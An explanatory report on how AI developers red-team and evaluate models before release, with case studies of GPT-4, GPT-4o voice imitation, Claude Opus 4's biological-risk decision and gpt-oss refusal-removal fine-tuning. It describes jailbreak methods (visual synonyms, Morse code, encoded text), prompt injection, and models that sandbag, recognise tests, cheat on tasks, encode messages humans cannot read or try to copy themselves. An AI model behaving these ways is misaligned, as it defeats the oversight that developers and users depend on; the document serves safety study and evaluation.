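# Red teaming and economic impact assessment of AI models before release

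## What is tested before an AI model is released, and who decides

Companies that build large AI models test them before release. Employees and invited outsiders attack a new model to learn how it fails, measure how good it is at dangerous tasks such as hacking, and check whether its safeguards work. Executives then decide whether to release it, and in what form. Some companies also study how a model could affect jobs, wages and output.

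The attacking part is called red teaming. People or other AI systems make structured attempts to get a model to fail, cause harm or break its rules, so that the developer finds the weaknesses before anyone else does. The name comes from the military. By the 1960s the US armed forces were using "red team" for the side that modelled the Soviet Union and "blue team" for the United States, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Computer security specialists later borrowed the term for examining a system's weak points as an attacker would. Caution about releasing AI models developed separately. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November,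 by which time it reported no strong evidence of misuse. This was the first well-known staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step as evidence accumulates. Few people in AI had heard of red teaming when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would have insiders and outsiders test their systems before release. An executive order that October required developers to share red-team results with the government, but it has since been rescinded, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes.

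### Red teaming, evaluations, audits and monitoring

*Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the practice as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled setting and with the developer. The definition is broad, and when Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat and Anthropic's on its early Claude models, they found little agreement on who should test, with what resources, or what should happen to the findings. Some testers on a time limit kept repeating the same kind of attack because it worked easily, and left harder ones untried. The number of successful attacks therefore depends on the testers and their working conditions as well as on the model.

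An evaluation, in the narrow sense, is a repeatable test with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, though some writers use the word for any measurement. A developer can run the same evaluation on this year's model and next year's and compare the scores, which open-ended attacks do not allow. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes another difference between benchmarks and the work of Microsoft's red team, which imitates real attacks on whole products. Some weaknesses exist only in whole products. For example, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, requires a model that reads web pages or e-mail.

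Developers often build evaluations from what red teamers find. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this for the image generator DALL-E 3. Red teamers found gaps around misleading images and self-harm, as well as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the language model passing requests to DALL-E 3 refused or rewrote the forbidden ones. The resulting test is easy to repeat, but it covers only dangers that somebody had already found.

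*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An auditor might check whether the company ran the tests it reports, and whether it ran them on the model it reports. Feffer and colleagues cite security writers who insist that red teaming "is not an audit", because people who think they are being audited may share less about the weaknesses they know of.

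After release, staff monitor real use for abuse and failures. This is needed because findings become outdated as developers adjust models and the software around them, and as users change their habits. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

*Organization Matters* (2025) finds that red teaming, auditing and content moderation increasingly overlap in workplaces. The distinction between kinds of testing matters to lawmakers. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a legal duty to "red-team" would be wide open to interpretation if the word covered every kind of testing.

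### What the model can do, what it tends to do, and whether safeguards hold

A model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards need separate tests, sometimes on separate versions of the model. If a tester asks a model for help making a toxin and it refuses, the refusal is evidence that one safeguard worked once. It does not show whether the model could have helped, or what the model would do unprompted while running a laboratory's software.

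The main difficulty in testing ability is elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. A model may fail a hacking exercise because it lacks the skill, because it refused to try, or because the tester wrote a clumsy prompt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing at the highest settings, using a variant that almost never refuses and the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. Even then, OpenAI treats a one-time result as a lower bound, since users may later find better techniques.

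Tests of behaviour place a model in a situation and record whether it lies, cheats or takes actions nobody asked for. A model that recognises the situation as a test may behave better than usual. Some models can now tell tests from real use and adjust their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A model that recognises a test of ability can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's policy in that case is to find a method that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to learn much from results beyond the specific settings tested. Mallen nonetheless sees fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat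 on a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal.

A safeguard is anything that limits harm from a capable model. OpenAI distinguishes refusals that withstand jailbreaks, monitoring that catches misuse in time, and access limited to people it trusts, and it lists different evidence for each. Testers can record how much effort a jailbreak takes, how quickly staff patch a known one, or how many accounts an attacker can open without detection. OpenAI used to test safeguards by rerunning its ability tests on the protected model, but it dropped that method as flawed in 2025. A low score might show only that the model refused the standard questions, not that it would withstand a determined person who keeps rephrasing them.

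### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's written policy for acting on test results. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. OpenAI's framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

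Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI may not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at Critical creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. In self-improvement, a model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach Critical is to produce a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

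Applying these definitions takes judgement. OpenAI sets scores in advance as indicators, but it weighs all the evidence when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) stated that the company could not rule out Critical ability in a coming model, Astra, which is a weaker claim than that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it acknowledges this publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI still based its risk decisions on the framework in May 2026, when it published a companion document on legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

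In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI scored the commitments in twelve such policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. One criterion is whether the company commits to having outsiders search for unknown risks before release and explains what time, access and expertise they will have. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and Amazon scored 10%, the mark for a bare mention.

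The zeros are scores for what the companies promised, and what they do can be better or worse. OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers for its major releases since 2022. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. Their scores also predate Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026. Given the zeros, an outsider reading these documents could not have held any of the companies to an open-ended search by outsiders.

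### From checkpoint to decision

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model, and testing can begin on early ones. In 2026 OpenAI introduced safety reviews stage by stage. What testers can find depends partly on which version they receive, and Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-offs.

| Version tested | What testers can learn | What they miss |
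|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot without safeguards | Emerging abilities, in time to influence later training | Abilities that later training brings out; the protections users will meet |
| Version with some safeguards, such as refusals | Whether those refusals work; abilities added by later training | The final product's protections |
| Version with model and system safeguards | How refusals and some product-level protections perform | Possibly the detection of abuse and enforcement against users |
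| Released product | The full set of protections in use | The chance to fix a problem before the public has access |

The developer's own staff usually test a model first, because they know how it was trained and have the early results. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model its framework covers, and an ambiguous result can lead to a "deep dive" with human experts or laboratory studies. External evaluators, organisations that test a model or review the developer's evidence, tend to come later and have less time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that external evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. OpenAI promises outside testing only where it judges that a release warrants it and where suitable testers are available. Government bodies also take part, and Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American AI institutes with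 finding safety problems that developers fixed before release.

Developers fix the problems that red teamers find, then test the model again. Red teamers working on DALL-E 2 got around its block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", requests for things that look like the forbidden content, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before launch. Each fix changes the model slightly, so a developer that doesn't retest is relying on results from a version it will not release.

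The evidence then goes to an internal safety body. At OpenAI, this is the Safety Advisory Group, which reads one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes, but it has no veto. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and may act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

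Outsiders can still find it hard to tell who made a particular decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company dissolved its preparedness team in July 2026 and divided the work by subject among senior staff elsewhere. In August OpenAI slowed its next model because of the model's cyber abilities, but did not say who made that decision.

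A developer has roughly five choices at the end of this process:

- It can release the model to all users with every planned feature.
- It can stage the release. GPT-2's stages were model sizes; a developer can also start with a small group of users.
- It can restrict features, for instance by having the public version decline certain hacking or biology tasks.
- It can delay, to build safeguards or gather more evidence.
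- It can withhold the model. That does not remove all the risk, since staff may still use it internally and thieves may still steal it.

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on the model's tests, results and safeguards. Evaluators complained to NPR that these cards can give little detail on how the developer reached its results.

### Economic impact assessment

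An economic impact assessment can estimate a model's potential effects on work and production at three levels. The most basic is whether the model can do a task, such as reconciling a set of accounts as well as a bookkeeper. The next is whether people and firms hand the work over, how often, and how much they check it. The broadest is the effect on jobs, wages and output. Success at one level does not guarantee an effect at the next. A model may reconcile accounts perfectly while firms keep their bookkeepers because clients want a person to answer for mistakes. Firms may also adopt the model and then employ more bookkeepers, if cheaper accounts bring in enough new customers.

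Before release, a company can directly observe only what the model can do. It can give the model real tasks and ask professionals to grade the answers. It can also calculate exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that an AI system could speed up substantially. Exposure is an estimate of what is possible, not a forecast of job loss. The model is not yet in widespread use, and a trial with a few selected customers is weak evidence of how others will use it. Effects on wages and employment take even longer to appear, and they depend on prices, competitors and employers' choices, which tests of the model do not include.

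Economic effects have little influence on the release decision under safety frameworks. None of the three areas OpenAI tracks concerns employment, and the company tracks only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of bookkeeping jobs would probably not meet that test, even if it became large.

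## GPT-4 and GPT-4o: how a company organises outside experts to attack a model

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, began recruiting outside experts to attack it the same month, and released it in March 2023. More than 50 people took part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could listen and speak as well as read and write, the company brought in more than 100. Both models are now several generations old, but OpenAI described the two campaigns in some detail, and Ahmad and colleagues set out the company's general method in November 2024. Together, these accounts show how such a campaign runs from start to finish.

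### Choosing the dangers and the testers

A campaign starts with threat modelling, which means identifying possible dangers and ranking them. For each area of testing, Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting with a hypothesis about what could go wrong, who would be harmed, and who or what would cause it. OpenAI's staff choose the first areas, because they have seen the early test results and expect the model to have improved in certain areas. They also consider past breaches of content policy and how people will probably use the product. Outside testers can then add areas or narrow them. For GPT-4, staff prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act on its own and seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they worried more about misleading pictures and bias.

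OpenAI's safety framework now names in advance some of the dangers that staff must always test for. GPT-4o was an early case. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that, alongside the red teaming, the company scored the model on cybersecurity, biological and similar weapons, persuasion and autonomy. A borderline score on persuasion put the model at medium risk overall, which still allowed a release under the rules at the time. OpenAI has since dropped persuasion from the areas it tracks.

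OpenAI chose GPT-4's testers for their research or experience in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, disinformation, law and education. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a *Financial Times* article, draws on interviews with more than a dozen of them. Those interviewed each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most earned about $100 an hour. If the rest worked on similar terms, the whole team spent between 500 and 2,000 hours on the model and cost at most about $200,000 in fees.

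One tester, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. With added tools, such as a directory of chemical manufacturers, the model also found a place to make the compound. OpenAI states in the system card that red teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances, which is slightly at odds with White's result unless suggesting a compound is a much smaller step than engineering one.

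OpenAI acknowledged that its selection of GPT-4 testers was biased towards people with ties to English-speaking Western countries and with higher education or industry experience. It was also biased towards the risks that universities and AI firms already had in mind. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester. Roya Pakzad, who worked in English and Farsi, found that GPT-4 invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi, which a team working only in English would have missed. The GPT-4o testers were a broader group who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them.

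OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes other kinds of outside work the company has since added. Independent laboratories run their own evaluations. Other specialists review OpenAI's methods where repeating the experiment would take too much computing power. Subject experts try out their own scenarios and fill in surveys; for GPT-5, biologists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI no longer calls this red teaming, a term it now keeps for stress-testing safeguards. It also runs a standing Red Teaming Network and has let individual safety researchers apply to try upcoming models, a programme it announced in *Early access for safety testing*.

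These outsiders are only partly independent. OpenAI offers to pay all of its external assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. The assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

### Which version the testers attack, and with what tools

GPT-4's testers first worked with early versions that had few safeguards, then with versions whose safeguards were still in development. OpenAI did not rely on the base model, which had only learned to predict text, because the experts found it hard to make it produce the behaviour they were looking for. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and gather resources, and found it ineffective at this. But the nonprofit never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts, and it could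 not train the model further for the task. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require experiments with the final version and with further training, and released GPT-4 before anyone had done them.

For GPT-4o the access widened in four phases.

| Phase | Testers | Version | What testers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints | Send text or audio and get one reply |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Add images and hold longer conversations |
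| 3 | 65 | Later checkpoints and release candidates with better safeguards | Receive images as well as text and speech |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Talk in real time, with video, in the iPhone app |

The phases had 170 places in total, so some people presumably took part more than once. Testing ran from early March to late June 2024, but OpenAI released the text version on May 13, with about six weeks of outside testing left, though much of that remaining work concerned speech. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes OpenAI's statement that testers had access for several months before deployment. That is consistent with the release of the voice feature, which came later and went first to a limited group.

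Testers get written instructions on the model's known abilities, its safeguards, the priorities and how to record results. OpenAI lets them explore freely when looking for unknown dangers and gives them set scenarios when checking a known one. The interface also affects what they find. An API lets testers send attempts by script, the consumer app shows what users will see, and a purpose-built page can display several answers side by side. GPT-4o's testers used an internal tool for the first three phases and the app only in the last.

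Testing has changed since then mainly because models now act as agents, using tools over many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated a model as a chatbot answering a user's question. In July 2025, experts from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI called this a preliminary step into this kind of red teaming. Testers have also gained more access. For GPT-5, biology and cybersecurity testers received versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's written reasoning, which might show signs of sandbagging.

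### From a tester's report to a repeatable test

OpenAI asks red teamers to write up each finding, usually in a fixed format. A report typically contains the prompt and the response, or the whole conversation, along with the type of harm, a severity rating and the tester's reasons for it. Staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the example and, if so, whether the response breaks it. If no policy applies, they write a new one or change how they want the model to behave. If testers disagree with the company, the company decides.

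OpenAI turns some red-team findings into evaluations, as it did with DALL-E 3. GPT-4's red teamers noticed that the model could encode and decode text in Base64, a scheme that turns data into ordinary characters. OpenAI then built tests of whether GPT-4 could encrypt or compress a message so that another model could recover it. This ability could matter if models used it to pass messages that people could not easily read.

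OpenAI also used red teamers' prompts to train GPT-4, rewarding it for refusing harmful requests. A developer that does this has to keep some prompts out of training to use as tests, since a model can do well on prompts it has trained on and still fail on new ones. By 2026, old findings were a permanent part of testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes regression tests, which check whether jailbreaks from earlier rounds work again, and an evaluation built from difficult requests from human red teamers and real use.

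### GPT-4o's imitation of its users' voices

In testing, GPT-4o occasionally replied in a voice that resembled the user's without being asked. OpenAI classified this as two problems, since a model that can copy voices could help with fraud and impersonation, and an assistant that changes voice mid-conversation is a faulty product.

OpenAI responded by training the model on examples in which the correct answer always came in one of a few preset voices, recorded with actors. It also built a classifier (a program that sorts material into categories) that checks the audio as the model produces it and stops the output if the voice does not match the chosen preset.

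OpenAI then tested the classifier on other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and assorted human recordings. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. OpenAI acknowledged that some conversations in languages other than English would end unnecessarily. If imitation is rarer in ordinary use than in the test samples, a larger share of the alarms will be false.

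The model itself could still imitate a user, and OpenAI listed this as a remaining weakness. OpenAI judged the risk minimal because the classifier would end the conversation. The classifier's perfect score supports that judgement for the kinds of samples OpenAI tried, but it gives no rate for ordinary conversations. OpenAI reported only that instances of the original fault were "rare".

Red teamers also found signs that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safeguards, but the evidence was anecdotal, and OpenAI's countermeasures for such problems were at an early stage when it published the system card. For the limited early release of the voice feature, OpenAI instructed the model not to sing at all, partly to avoid reproducing copyrighted songs.

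### People, automated attackers and combinations of the two

In manual red teaming, people write the attacks and judge the responses. In automated red teaming, an AI model or a set of templates produces the attacks, and a classifier often grades the results. Mixed methods start with human-written prompts and use a model to generate more from them.

People are better placed to notice a failure that nobody has defined yet, such as the model imitating a user's voice. OpenAI had converted many of its written tests into speech, but it normally scored only a transcript of the model's answer. A transcript does not record the voice, so those tests would have passed a harmless sentence spoken in an imitation of the user's voice. After testers identified the problem, OpenAI could build a classifier for it.

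Automated attackers can try thousands of variations on one idea, including ones too tedious for a person. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI used intensive automated red teaming to find universal jailbreaks (single methods that unlock many kinds of forbidden help), then extended its safeguards to cover them. For GPT-6 Astra, it ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The weak point is the grading, because a classifier that misses a kind of harm will count a successful attack as a failure, however many attempts the system makes.

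Red teamers outside the leading laboratories have been less enthusiastic about automation. For *Organization Matters*, researchers at Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One interviewee found a partly automated method useful. He collected false stories from the web and had ChatGPT rewrite each into many versions, and his colleagues adopted the technique.

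### When the testing comes last

The same interviews show how a company can weaken a red team without limiting its technical access. Eleven participants described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. By that stage, a serious finding can mean an expensive redesign and a missed launch date. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, a boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another, testing weather-prediction software, got far enough into its systems to pause the sensors. The team generated fake disaster reports, which managers at first thought might make good promotional material, but the managers then grew furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

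The participants were few and young, with an average age of 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The researchers found some of them through other participants. Their employers ranged from a fashion app to a government research institute, and the interviews don't show how OpenAI treats its testers. They do establish that such pressure exists, which is a reason to ask of any campaign whether there was still time to act on its findings. GPT-4o's first testers started on unfinished checkpoints, when there was still room for changes, but the text release in the middle of the campaign left less room.

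The researchers recommend red teaming throughout development, even though some early findings will not apply to the finished model. In their interviews, waiting until late in development was worse, because a late finding became a problem for whoever had reported it.

### Who decides what counts as harm

In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues question whose interests red teaming protects, who gets to define bad behaviour, and whether the public is being kept safe or used as a resource. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events, including one at DEF CON in 2023 that one of the two organisations behind the study had helped to host. At these events, members of the public could attack systems that companies had already built, but had no say in what the companies built. Singh and colleagues also think that testing a model only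 by sending it prompts is too narrow. Red teams in the military and in computer security also examine the organisation around a system, because accidents often begin in the organisation's routines.

Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, tried hard to get GPT-4 to recommend conversion therapy, even posing as a religious user, but it kept pushing back. Sap told Murgia that OpenAI had made some politically laden choices in countering bias. Many people would approve of the model's resistance to recommending conversion therapy, but OpenAI chose it, and a tester who disagreed could only report the behaviour.

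The objection has less force for nerve agents than for politics or religion, since almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should not help make nerve agents. Wider participation would not remove disagreement, and Singh and colleagues themselves warn against treating the public interest as a single thing. But it could change which complaints the company hears before release. Ahmad and colleagues accept part of the criticism, and call for more work on including public views of how models should behave and for outsiders to specify the thresholds that go with red teaming.

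### The limits OpenAI lists

Ahmad and colleagues name six problems with their own method.

- Findings go out of date as models and products change.
- Campaigns cost time and money that smaller organisations may not have. GPT-4's fees were modest, but OpenAI also needed staff to run the campaign and act on the results.
- Testers can suffer psychological harm from thinking like attackers and reading or viewing disturbing material. The white paper recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Most of the companies in *Organization Matters* offered no formal psychological support.
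- A newly discovered jailbreak is itself dangerous information if it leaks.
- Early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.
- As models improve, testers need more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and more effort to break the safeguards.

Agents have added a danger that is not on the list, because they can act outside the test environment during a test. Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models, set up hacking exercises that it meant to keep offline, but OpenAI later disclosed that a configuration error had given the models internet access.

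### Why a red team cannot show that a model is safe

One successful attack proves that a failure is possible. If a tester obtains dangerous instructions from a particular version of a model, harmless conversations do not disprove that failure, however many there are. Red teaming is well suited to finding out whether such failures are possible, and it does not need a representative sample for this.

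Red teaming does not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because testers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble and follow up whatever looks promising. A 30% success rate across 100 attacks does not mean that 30% of conversations go wrong, or even 30% of malicious ones. GPT-4's testers found that the model could shorten research into dangerous materials by several hours compared with search engines, but OpenAI noted that the testers had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to use it for that purpose. OpenAI also warned that it had picked the examples in the system card to illustrate particular risks.

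Estimating how often a model fails requires a random sample of real use, and even a sample with no failures leaves some doubt. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A thousand conversations without a failure are therefore still compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 in every million. Before release, there is no real use to sample. Heather Frase, who tested whether GPT-4 could assist crime, told Murgia that testing has to continue after launch because "things behave differently once they're actually in use".

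Even a large random sample is not enough to test a model against deliberate attackers, who look for a method that works and then repeat it. A red team that finds nothing has shown only that its own methods failed in the time it had, and someone else may try a method it did not think of. GPT-4's testers had studied encoded text, and OpenAI had built evaluations around their findings. Yet after launch a software engineer, Shane Jones, reported that GPT-4 would sometimes produce images it had refused to produce in plain English if the request was in Morse code.

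## Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss: deciding whether a model crosses a biological risk threshold

Tests rarely settle whether a model has reached a capability threshold. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each had to judge this for biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold, and in May it released the model under stronger safeguards. OpenAI judged that its gpt-oss models stayed below OpenAI's own threshold, and in August it published their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone could then download the weights, and OpenAI could not recall the copies.

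Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds in similar terms. Anthropic's is significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, in obtaining and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's High threshold is meaningful help to novices in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Both thresholds depend on how much the model adds to what people could do without it, so perfect recall of textbook biology counts for little if a search engine would have served as well.

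### How much Claude Opus 4 helped novices

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task by comparing those who use it with those who don't. The Claude Opus 4 system card describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, so that refusals would not hide its capabilities. Each group had 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic hired through two contractors. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a rubric that covered the key steps.

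The control group averaged 25% (± 13 points) and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% (± 13). Dividing the assisted score by the unassisted one gives an uplift of 2.53. The group with Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released alongside Opus 4, averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

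Opus 4 was therefore just under the lower limit. The uplift would have reached it if the assisted group had averaged 70%, seven points higher. The ratio is even more sensitive to the unassisted score. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have produced an uplift of exactly 2.8. In a group of 8 to 10 people, replacing one participant could change the average by those 2.5 points.

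Ho and Berg (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that the upper limit, five times the control group's 25%, is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached that limit against this control group. Anthropic listed an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means a gain of 80 points, no model could have reached it either. Ho and Berg add that Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores. They accept that publishing the rubric might help an attacker, but see no such reason for withholding the range.

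Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including the plans made with Opus 4. Anthropic also calls text-based trials much weaker proxies for real events, which depend on materials, practical skill and persistence. Few developers had attempted even this kind of trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies and lists a trial only for Anthropic, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier one for Meta's Llama 3.

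### From "cannot rule out" to stronger safeguards

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, paired its thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every earlier Claude model had needed only ASL-2. The argument for releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3 went as follows.

1. The policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that had reached the threshold, and also for one that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it.
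2. To show that a model is far enough below, Anthropic relied mainly on "rule-out" tests. If a model does badly on them, the company can be confident that it lacks the dangerous ability.
3. Opus 4 did not do badly enough on these tests. Its uplift was close to the limit, and other results were mixed.
4. Anthropic therefore could not show that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold.
5. The ASL-3 safeguards therefore applied, whether or not Opus 4 had actually crossed it.

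The third premise depended on judgement. Opus 4 completed two long virology exercises using software tools, and Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the danger and one above 80% as a sign of it. The model scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned it for three days and found substantially greater risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts on only 17, which was one fewer than its predecessor and below Anthropic's warning level of 27.

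The decision on Sonnet 4 shows how much room the policy left for interpretation, since no formula determined what counted as "sufficiently far". Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology exercises, which was also too high to rule out the danger on those tests alone. But it provided less uplift than Opus 4, and Deloitte's specialists rated it clearly below Opus 4. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold and released it with level 2 safeguards.

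One reason for caution is that wrongly withholding ASL-3 safeguards could do more harm than applying them unnecessarily. Unnecessary safeguards would raise Anthropic's computing costs and block some legitimate questions, but the company could later remove them, and it said it might do so if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold. If Anthropic wrongly withheld the safeguards, the model might help someone carry out a mass killing. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, described the worry as help to "a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had started work on the safeguards in advance, although its previous model did not need them.

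As safeguards against misuse, Anthropic added classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful material. It also looks for jailbreaks in past use and pays outsiders to find them. It mainly targets universal jailbreaks, which would let someone extract long chains of weapons advice, and does not try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. To prevent theft of the model's weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives staff a chance to notice.

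Ho and Berg reviewed eight companies' biological tests and found no strong evidence in them that language models could enable amateurs to build a biological weapon. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out, and the policy required the company to show that its model was safe. Such a rule gives developers a reason to build better tests, since weak ones can rule out very little.

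Anthropic still chose the tests, set the thresholds and interpreted the results. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) objects to this arrangement, noting that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their products' safety. It calls for governments, universities and civil society to help set the thresholds for AI.

Anthropic's approach has since changed. A later Claude system card covers red teaming with the US testing centre CAISI and an uplift trial in virology for the next level, ASL-4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. In October 2025 Anthropic (2025) published a pilot "risk report" on Opus 4, a written argument about how likely the model was to cause a catastrophe through its own sabotage. The report did not affect the biological decision, but Anthropic presented it as an example of the evidence it expected to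 need for more capable models. Anthropic also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the argument, and published the review. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

### Testing an open model after retraining it

Anthropic's classifiers and monitoring would not work on gpt-oss, because an attacker can run the model on their own computer. The smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, runs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Refusal training is built into the weights, but an attacker can undo it by training the model further, and people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

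Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates don't show how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. OpenAI found that the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, was below the company's High thresholds, and then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible.

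Wallace and colleagues first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained one copy further in biology and web browsing, and another on hacking exercises. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match.

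Safeguards that limit the training data might survive retraining, since a model cannot easily provide information it never learned. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained on the full biology datasets. The two models' biology scores were also similar, so the halving apparently had little effect.

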